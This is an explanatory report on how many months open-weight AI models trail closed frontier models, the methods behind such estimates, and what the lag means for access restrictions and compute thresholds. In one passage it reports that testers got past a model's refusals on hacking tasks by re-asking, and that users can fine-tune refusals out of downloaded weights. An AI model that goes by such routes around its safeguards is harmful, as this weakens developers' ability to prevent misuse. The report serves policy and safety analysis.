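# How long open-weight and cheap AI models take to match the frontier, and what that means for access restrictions and compute thresholds

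## What does it mean for open models to be months behind?

A closed AI model stays under its developer's control, and people use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and modify. The flagship models of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, while most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), Z.ai (the maker of GLM) and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). Closed models have led for years, and open-weight models have reached the same test scores some months later. That delay matters for safety because as long as only closed models can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network unaided, a handful of developers can decide who gets to use the ability.

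### Weights, compute and benchmarks

A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. To find their values, the developer trains the model with software that runs it on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", which traditionally means publishing the code, data and methods as well. Few AI releases go that far. Of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Withholding the code, data and methods makes it harder for a rival to train a similar model, but it doesn't stop anyone from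 using or altering the existing one.

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total used to make a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, puts it at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers. A common rule of thumb is two FLOP per active parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so each token takes roughly 74 billion FLOP, and training the model took about as much compute as generating 54 trillion tokens. Anyone can download the trained weights for free and pay only to run the model.

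The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight or cheap model reaching it. The frontier is the best performance of any publicly known model on a given date. Performance is measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' average success rates over five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning author Raschka (2026), estimates that DeepSeek-R1, when it came out, matched the level the closed frontier had first reached 130 days earlier, around the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. Such counts start when the closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the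 same scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer.

### Why nobody can take weights back

Every request to a closed model passes through a service that its developer controls, which gives the developer most of its power to limit misuse. The developer can log the request, screen it with a classifier (a program that flags, for example, attempts to write malware), refuse it, or ban the account. If users find a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix the safeguards for everyone at once. It can also restrict the model to customers it has checked or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

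None of this works on a copy that runs on someone else's computer. The developer never sees the request and has no account to close. The only remaining safeguards are those it trained into the weights before release, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a user who holds the weights can often train that tendency out. Sometimes retraining isn't even necessary. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, occasionally refused one of the hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. According to Özcan and colleagues, changing a model's behaviour through fine-tuning (further training on new data) takes little money or effort, and users can accidentally weaken the safeguards while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

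A developer can forbid certain uses in an open-weight model's licence but has little means of enforcing the ban. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

The developer also can't take back an open release. It can delete the file from its own site, but by then other people have copied it, modified it and passed it on, and nobody can monitor copies on private machines. Özcan and colleagues describe this as having "no undo button". This is the main reason the date of an open release matters so much. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability three months after launch, it can still restrict or withdraw a closed model, but with an open-weight model it can only warn people.

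Users sometimes get closed models to produce forbidden answers, and competitors collect the outputs as training data, but the developer can respond the next day. Open weights also have large benefits, which is why so many organisations want them. AISI lists private hosting with no data going back to the provider, adaptation to special tasks, a stable base that no provider can change or retire, and some safety research that is impossible without the weights.

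### Three lags that people confuse

"Open models are four months behind" means that weights matching a closed model are published four months after that model comes out. Epoch AI measured an average lag of about that length for the first months of 2026. Published weights can still be too large to run on a personal computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Even in a heavily compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, the file takes up 1,400 gigabytes, while the best gaming graphics card holds 32. Someone who wants to run such a model has to own or rent a large server. A company or criminal group with money can afford one, but renting means dealing with a firm that keeps customer records.

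Models small enough to run on a personal computer take longer to match the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In Mozilla's September 2026 figures for one widely used index of general ability, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by 3 points, the best model that runs on one server trailed by 10, and the best that runs on one graphics card trailed by 23.

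In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, the engineer Ahmad Osman predicted that in late 2027 a single gaming card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. This would be a newer, more efficient model, since GLM-5.2 itself will never fit on the card. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from February 2026. If the forecast holds for those tasks too, a gaming card will match those closed models nearly two years after they came out. The forecast is one practitioner's guess, which Osman called conservative, and it concerns a much larger model than those Epoch AI compared in 2025, but it is a reason not to treat the lag of 6 to 12 months as constant.

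The remaining lag is the time until another developer can train an equal model itself, with far less computing power than the original took. Epoch AI compares the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 with 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, the closed model it rivalled on some benchmarks. That would be a tenfold saving, but the o1 figure is little more than an informed guess, and Epoch AI warns that many claims about how cheap DeepSeek-R1 was are exaggerated. A developer whose best model trails the frontier (a follower) can save compute by finding better methods, copying other people's, or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation).

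A company or a government could catch up in this sense by training an equal model and keeping it private, and no public ranking would record it. Most open releases also follow this step. DeepSeek first had to train a model that could compete with o1, and then it chose to publish the weights. The commonly quoted lag therefore includes both the time a follower needs to train the model and the time it takes to decide on release. A policy may affect only one of these, since rules on publishing weights apply to the release decision and chip restrictions apply to training.

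### The licence gap and the national gap

Newspapers often report the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every frontier model was American, and the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. It noted that this lag closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The two comparisons therefore involve nearly the same models.

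The match comes from business decisions, and there are exceptions on both sides. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its interface, so that model counts towards the national gap but not the licence gap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American and open-weight. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released a much stronger American open-weight model, Ergo, for software work (Amazon, 2026). Two days later, by Raschka's estimate, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo was 177 days behind. So the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, even though American closed models led the world.

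The gap between countries and the gap between closed and open models can also narrow at different times. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days, the model had narrowed the gap between the countries but not the one between closed and open models. A foreign government could already worry about the model, while a hacker who wanted a copy without safeguards had to wait for the weights.

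Companies also change their policies. Epoch AI describes how Meta, once the most vocal American advocate of open models, backed away from releasing its best ones, while the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. If the leading Chinese developers all stopped publishing weights, the licence gap would immediately start to widen, but the national gap would stay the same. An American ban on publishing weights would have prevented the release of Ergo but not of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger model on the December figures.

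### Two chokepoints and the time they last

Policies that rely on these lags borrow the idea of a chokepoint from arms control. A chokepoint is an ingredient or step that nobody can do without and that a few parties can guard. Enriched uranium is the classic example. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but enrichment still takes a specialised industrial plant, usually with thousands of centrifuges, and inspectors can weigh what comes out. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Better designs need somewhat less, but every design needs a substantial amount, so guarding the material remains useful for a very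 long time.

AI has two rough equivalents. One is access to the model. The developer keeps the weights private and decides who may use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. But the weights are a file rather than a scarce physical material, and keeping them private loses most of its purpose once somebody else publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

The other is computing power, which is closer to uranium, because advanced chips are expensive objects that a government can control or count. The United States restricts their export to China. The European Union counts the computation they perform. Its AI Act uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply to a model. The reason to count training compute is that it is a useful proxy for what a model can do, according to Epoch AI. But the comparison with uranium fails in one respect, because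 the compute needed for a given capability keeps shrinking as developers improve their methods and data, a trend known as algorithmic progress. Developers can therefore later reach the same capability with an amount of compute that nobody monitors.

Both AI chokepoints therefore work only for a limited time. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears N months later. Restricted access then delays anyone who can rent a server by at most N months. It delays someone with only a gaming computer for longer, and a state that can train its own model perhaps for less. Those N months are the preparation window, in which defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable one without safeguards. N is a forecast, but most published lags measure how long ago the frontier was where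 the follower is now. scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and the two can differ by months.

A control on computing power stops working for a given capability once an equally capable model can be trained with less compute than the legal threshold, or less than export rules can keep buyers from getting. When that happens depends on how much compute the first such model needed and how fast the requirement falls, so it can be before or after the N months are up.

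## How is a lag in months calculated from test scores?

To calculate a lag, an analyst compares two lists of dated test scores, one for closed models and one for open-weight models. The analyst has to choose the tests, decide how close two scores must be to count as equal, and pick the dates to count between. For DeepSeek-R1, different choices can produce a lag of 34 days or 130 days.

### Threshold crossing

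The simplest method is to pick a benchmark score, say 60%, and count the time from when a closed model first reaches it to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025. If these were the first closed and open-weight models to reach a given score, the lag for that score is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

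An estimate from one threshold is not very reliable, so an analyst might set a threshold every five percentage points and average the lags. A strong new model often crosses several thresholds at once. If the same two models set the lag at each of them, it makes sense to count that lag only once, because the repeats add no information. Missing tests are a bigger problem. If nobody ran o1-preview on the benchmark, the lag is measured from a later closed model and comes out too short, while a missing DeepSeek-R1 result makes it too long because the lag then ends at a later open model.

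A close relative of this method starts from the open-weight model's own score. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as

gap = D − T

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. yaroslavvb applies the formula only to open-weight models that beat every earlier one, which leaves 23 of 324. Raschka's 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 come from the same formula, applied to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

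The same formula gives a very different lag on another index. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, o1-preview has 135.8 points and o1-mini, a smaller model released the same day, has 136.6. DeepSeek-R1 has 139.7, and the full o1, released on 17 December 2024, has 142.7. The first closed model to match DeepSeek-R1 was therefore o1, only 34 days earlier. But the best earlier open-weight model had just 133.1 points, so DeepSeek-R1 was also the first open-weight model to pass 134, 135 and 136, which closed models had reached 130 days before it. With a threshold at every whole point from 134 to 139, three lags are 130 days and three are 34, for an average of 82 days.

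The relevant lag depends on the score at which a capability appears. If a dangerous ability appears at 135 points on this scale, only closed models had it for 130 days, compared with 34 days if it appears at 139 points.

### Item response theory

Both methods need scores that stay comparable for years, and single benchmarks rarely provide them. Most become too easy within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index. Hard tests are too difficult to rank old models reliably. yaroslavvb used an index built on hard recent tests, on which models from 2023 score so low that their order is mostly noise. The index ranked a small model called Solar Mini above stronger rivals, so yaroslavvb had to exclude that model.

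Averaging the percentages from many benchmarks doesn't solve this, because different models take different tests, and 40% on a hard one can mean more than 80% on an easy one. Examiners have long faced the same problem with students who sit different exams. Their solution is item response theory (IRT), which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who solved what. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory:

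p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, since σ(0) = 0.5. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual successes and failures. CAISI gives equal weight to its five subject areas, so a subject with many benchmarks doesn't dominate the result.

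The formula becomes easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds:

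odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

In CAISI's evaluation of May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 has 1260. The difference of 460 points gives 10^1.15, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as good. CAISI puts a margin of 28 points on each score. If the two errors are independent, the ratio lies somewhere between 11 and 18. What it means in percentages depends on the task:

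| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The difference looks smaller in a benchmark's average score, because most benchmarks contain some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that both nearly always fail. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 99%, a 50% and a 1% chance of solving three tasks, it averages 50%. GPT-5.5, with odds 14 times as good on each, averages only 69%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79% for GPT-5.5, an odds ratio of about 4.4. This ratio may also be below 14 partly because GPT-5.5 has a smaller lead on abstract reasoning, whereas the formula assumes that one model leads another by the same amount on every kind of task.

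CAISI converts points to months by finding the closed model with the most similar score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also uses trend lines. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes fitting a straight line through the scores of models that beat every earlier one from the same country, starting with o1. This makes the estimate depend less on when individual models happened to be released, but it assumes that progress was steady.

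The fitted abilities can also be wrong. Test designers developed IRT for large groups of people whose abilities roughly follow a bell curve and who answer a moderate number of questions. AI evaluations involve few models and thousands of tasks, and the models' abilities often fall into clusters. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical fitting methods sometimes failed on benchmarks that large. Faster methods could handle them but gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unusually distributed. CAISI's fits use 35 models, so small differences in its results warrant some caution. A score based on few tasks is even less reliable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had to rate Kimi K3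 from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the margin of error for Kimi K3 was wider than for any other model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one number for a model's general ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra parameter α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the reasoning test above, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, are equally difficult by this measure, with D at 145.4. But the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A gap of 8 points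 therefore multiplies the odds by 5.4 on ARC-AGI and by 1.9 on WeirdML.

The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects the scores for lucky guesses and faulty questions. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. An early version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower tiers, so the highest possible score was 57% and a raw 40% becomes 70%. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four scores. It makes no assumption about how ability grows over time or with training compute. Assuming steady progress would partly determine the lag that the index is used to measure.

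The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. It refits the scores when new results come in, so old scores change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the changes as slight, but they can affect the calculated lag. The closed GPT-5.5 Pro led the open-weight Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the May 2026 data and by 10.7 points in the September data.

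Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 a year. Epoch AI calculated the higher figure by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Four months or six

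Epoch AI's estimate of four months is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the number of days between the two dates.

Every score has some error, so Epoch AI used a method called the bootstrap to define "significantly". It drew at random from its full list of benchmark results to make a new list of the same length, in which some results appeared twice and others not at all. It fitted the index to the new list and repeated this many times, which showed how much each score depends on the results that happen to be available. It compared the two models within the same refit because a draw with few mathematics results, for example, affects both of them. If the open-weight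 model beat the older one in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.

The 5% rule can greatly change the lag, as it could for Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026. Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points in the May data, more than any closed model before Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and had 153.5. By these central estimates, 17 November was the last day the frontier was not ahead of Kimi K2.6, so the lag on its release day was 154 days. If Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in 10% of the refits, but higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, in only 3%, it would count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the 5% rule. The last matching day would move to 10 December, and the lag would shrink to 131 days. If it also scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro in 6% of the refits, the last matching day would move to 4 February, the day before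 the next record-setting model came out, and the lag would fall to 75 days.

The 5% rule can shorten a lag but never lengthen it. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months is the better estimate, because a model that wins in only one refit out of twenty is probably still behind. Noisier data also shortens the lag under the 5% rule, even if no open-weight model has improved, because it makes a tie harder to rule out. The four-month figure is still useful to a defender who wants to know how soon open-weight models could plausibly have caught up.

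### Turning a score gap into months

Another way to calculate the lag is to divide the gap in scores by the frontier's rate of improvement. Over the same months, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the frontier. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes 8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months to rise that far. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to a lag of 6 to 9 months.

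That is three months more than the headline estimate, and the 5% rule accounts for two of them. The remaining month is small enough to come from rounding, the shift in scores between May and September, or a difference in what the two methods measure. A new closed model widens the score gap immediately but hardly changes the look-back. On 20 April, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind the frontier, which converts to 5.3 months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months, while the look-back from Kimi K2.6 to November grew by only three days.

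An earlier estimate has a similar mismatch. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, which equals six months of progress at the recent rate and more at the slower pace before reasoning models. Converting points into months works best for averages over a period when the frontier rose steadily, and is rough for a single model. Epoch AI's trend line predicts that a record-setting model released in early December 2026 would score between 165 and 175, a range that equals more than eight months of progress at the recent rate.

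### Looking back and looking ahead

All the lags so far are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of today's best open-weight model. The preparation window depends on the forward-looking lag, which is the time until an open-weight model matches a new closed model.

Gemini 3 Pro shows how the backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ. When it came out in November 2025, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2 Thinking, with 146.1 points in Epoch AI's September scores. A closed model, OpenAI's o3, had first reached that level 216 days earlier, so the backward-looking lag was about seven months. No open-weight model overtook Gemini 3 Pro until Kimi K3, whose weights were due on 27 July 2026, so the forward-looking lag was 251 days, or more than eight months. Anyone who had used the backward-looking lag as a forecast would have underestimated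 the length of Gemini 3 Pro's lead by five weeks.

Forward-looking averages can understate recent lags, because many of those lags haven't ended yet. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight ones with 337. No open-weight model had crossed any threshold between those scores, so the lags for those thresholds were unfinished. If an analyst drops unfinished lags and sorts the rest by the closed model's date, recent lags will look short regardless of their true length. A closed model that is six months old can't yet have a finished lag of eight months. An analyst can avoid this bias by sorting lags by the open-weight model's date, or by including unfinished lags as minimum values.

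A backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it matched had changed. The wait for what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do was still 64 days, and the extra 29 days show only that no open-weight model had yet matched anything the closed developers had released in the meantime.

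Lags at release are shorter than daily averages partly because the lag grows each day until the next record-setting open-weight model comes out. Suppose every such model is 64 days behind the frontier at release, and the next one follows 60 days later. The lag rises from 64 days to 124, falls back to 64, and averages 94. Raschka and yaroslavvb mostly report lags at release, while Epoch AI averages over all days, including the 70 days in early 2026 when no open-weight model beat Kimi K2.5.

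### Lucky first crossings

Any method that looks for the first model to reach a score will tend to find a lucky one. Suppose a model's true score is 57%, and measured scores typically miss the true value by 3 points in either direction. The model then has about a 16% chance of measuring 60% or more. If testers run five closed models and one open-weight model, all of this quality, the chance that at least one closed model reaches 60% is about 58%, while the open-weight model's chance is still 16%. The lag will therefore probably be counted from too early a date, and open-weight developers will probably need a better model to end it.

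Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open-weight ones, so luck probably makes the measured lag too long. The bias reverses when testers run many open-weight models and few closed ones. Combining many benchmarks, as CAISI and Epoch AI do, reduces the luck in each score but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI also takes a model's best result on each benchmark across all the settings tested, such as different limits on how long the model may reason. Its data lists Claude Opus 4.6 in at least six settings, and each adds a chance of a lucky high score.

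## How far behind are open-weight models in general ability, and why do estimates differ?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the closed frontier in general ability, meaning performance across many kinds of task, such as mathematics, science, programming and office work. The table lists the main estimates. Two rows separate public tests, whose questions anyone can download, from private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret. The Mozilla row relies on data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours they take a skilled person.

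| Published | Source | Tests | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Several separate benchmarks | Best up to 2024 | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 9 public benchmarks | Best at the time | 4 to 6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 8 private benchmarks | Best at the time | 8 to 10 months |
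| May 2026 | CAISI | 16 benchmarks, some private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | 15 benchmarks, some private | GLM-5.2 | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | METR task lengths | Trend | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
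| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |

The drop in estimates after 2024 mostly reflects a change of method. In 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's conclusion that the best open model was about a year behind. The example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out that July, 16 months after the first version of GPT-4, and matched it. Raschka put the same model 71 days behind, because it also matched a closed model from May 2024. On Epoch AI's index, it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model that summer, so there was no gap for seven weeks.

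These figures are consistent. Open-weight models needed 16 months to reach GPT-4's level, but closed models had barely improved on it in that time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI designed GPT-4's immediate successors to be cheaper and faster, not smarter.

Epoch AI's three-month average covers much of the same period as its 2024 estimate, so comparing the two doesn't show how the lag changed. The average is also imprecise, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later rise to four months is well within that range.

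Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lead means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, because the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months in its fit (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, completes half of the tasks that take a person about 12 hours. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would complete half of those that take about 7 hours. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's data.

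### Is the gap closing?

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the gap seems to have narrowed rapidly. yaroslavvb found that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then was 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June. But in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since on both public and private tests.

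DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out 25 days apart. On yaroslavvb's chart, DeepSeek V3, which didn't reason at length before answering, matched Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from early 2024. DeepSeek-R1, which did reason at length, matched o1-preview. The lag behind closed models therefore shrinks over time if the trend starts from DeepSeek V3 but grows if it starts from DeepSeek-R1.

Cloutier and colleagues try to avoid this problem by dividing the history of language models into eras, each with its own benchmarks. They measure how long open-weight models took to catch the first leading closed model of each era, and conclude that the time halves from one era to the next. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents (models that work through many steps with tools). But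 GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. If the latest era starts with GPT-5.2, the time has fallen by less than a third.

Much of the real narrowing has been in programming. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. On the coding index, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the others it grew moderately, and the average stayed flat at just under five months. This helps explain the strong trend in the Intelligence Index, since by scaling01's count 58% of its weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, where open-weight models have gained most.

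The title of Dborin's post comes from extending the trend on the Intelligence Index. In June 2026, a straight line through the lags since summer 2024 projected a lag of zero on about 3 December. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, offered the date partly as a joke and used the 18 measures to show why nobody should rely on it. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Open-weight models hadn't caught up on the Intelligence Index either. The next day, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index.

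Six weeks earlier the prediction had looked much better. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 for the new model, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with 53. The gap grew from 3 points to 11 or 12 after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, though some of that change may be due to Artificial Analysis's occasional revisions of the index. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, the shortest Raschka reports, but Llama 3.1 405B's lag in 2024 was at most a week longer.

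Other extrapolations put the crossing later. In Mozilla's fit, the task length of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch AI's index. These dates deserve no more trust than Dborin's, because a straight line fitted to a shrinking lag always falls below zero eventually, which puts the followers ahead whether or not they have a way to take the lead.

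The evidence best supports a lag that has fluctuated around four to six months since 2023, with a real reduction in programming. The same lag also represents a larger gap in ability than it used to. At the rates Epoch AI measured, four months of progress now amounts to nearly 5 ECI points, compared with 2 before reasoning models.

### Did Kimi K3 erase the American lead?

The debate was most intense in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios wrote that America's commanding lead was gone and that K3 had caught up with models that had been at the frontier weeks earlier. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the usual estimate of six to eight months was out of date and that the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks" (quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

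There was good evidence for this. Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of web-page design in which people choose between two models' work without knowing which is which. It had 1,679 points, according to The Decoder, and Claude Fable 5 had 1,631. That lead means voters would prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. On the popular Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored 57, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01, who rejects the claim of parity, calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, so "weeks" was a fair description of what it showed.

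The results in mathematics were very different. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems, compared with nearly 90% for some closed models. It was also far behind in hacking, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). From the first available results, scaling01 calculated a provisional ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

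Moonshot's announcement, quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*, acknowledged that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the model brittle in a way that suggested tuning to the benchmarks. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with six as the best guess. The post also noted that Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum reasoning effort, at which K3 typically used many more tokens than the closed models. Clark has a commercial interest in the question, and thezvi's estimate is a judgement from early reports, but both assessments fit the ECI result.

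Later measurements support the sceptics. Axios's claim was true of web-page design but not of AI in general. By 1 September, Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points between the best closed and open-weight models, or a little over four months at the frontier's recent pace. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

The claim was also exaggerated because people make such comparisons on the day a new open-weight model comes out, when the measured lag is shortest. thezvi counts ten earlier occasions since DeepSeek-R1 that caused, or could have caused, the same alarm.

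### The same model on different tests

Differences in dates and formulas explain some of the disagreement between estimates, but a large part remains when everyone is looking at the same model:

| Model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on another set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | 8 months (CAISI) |
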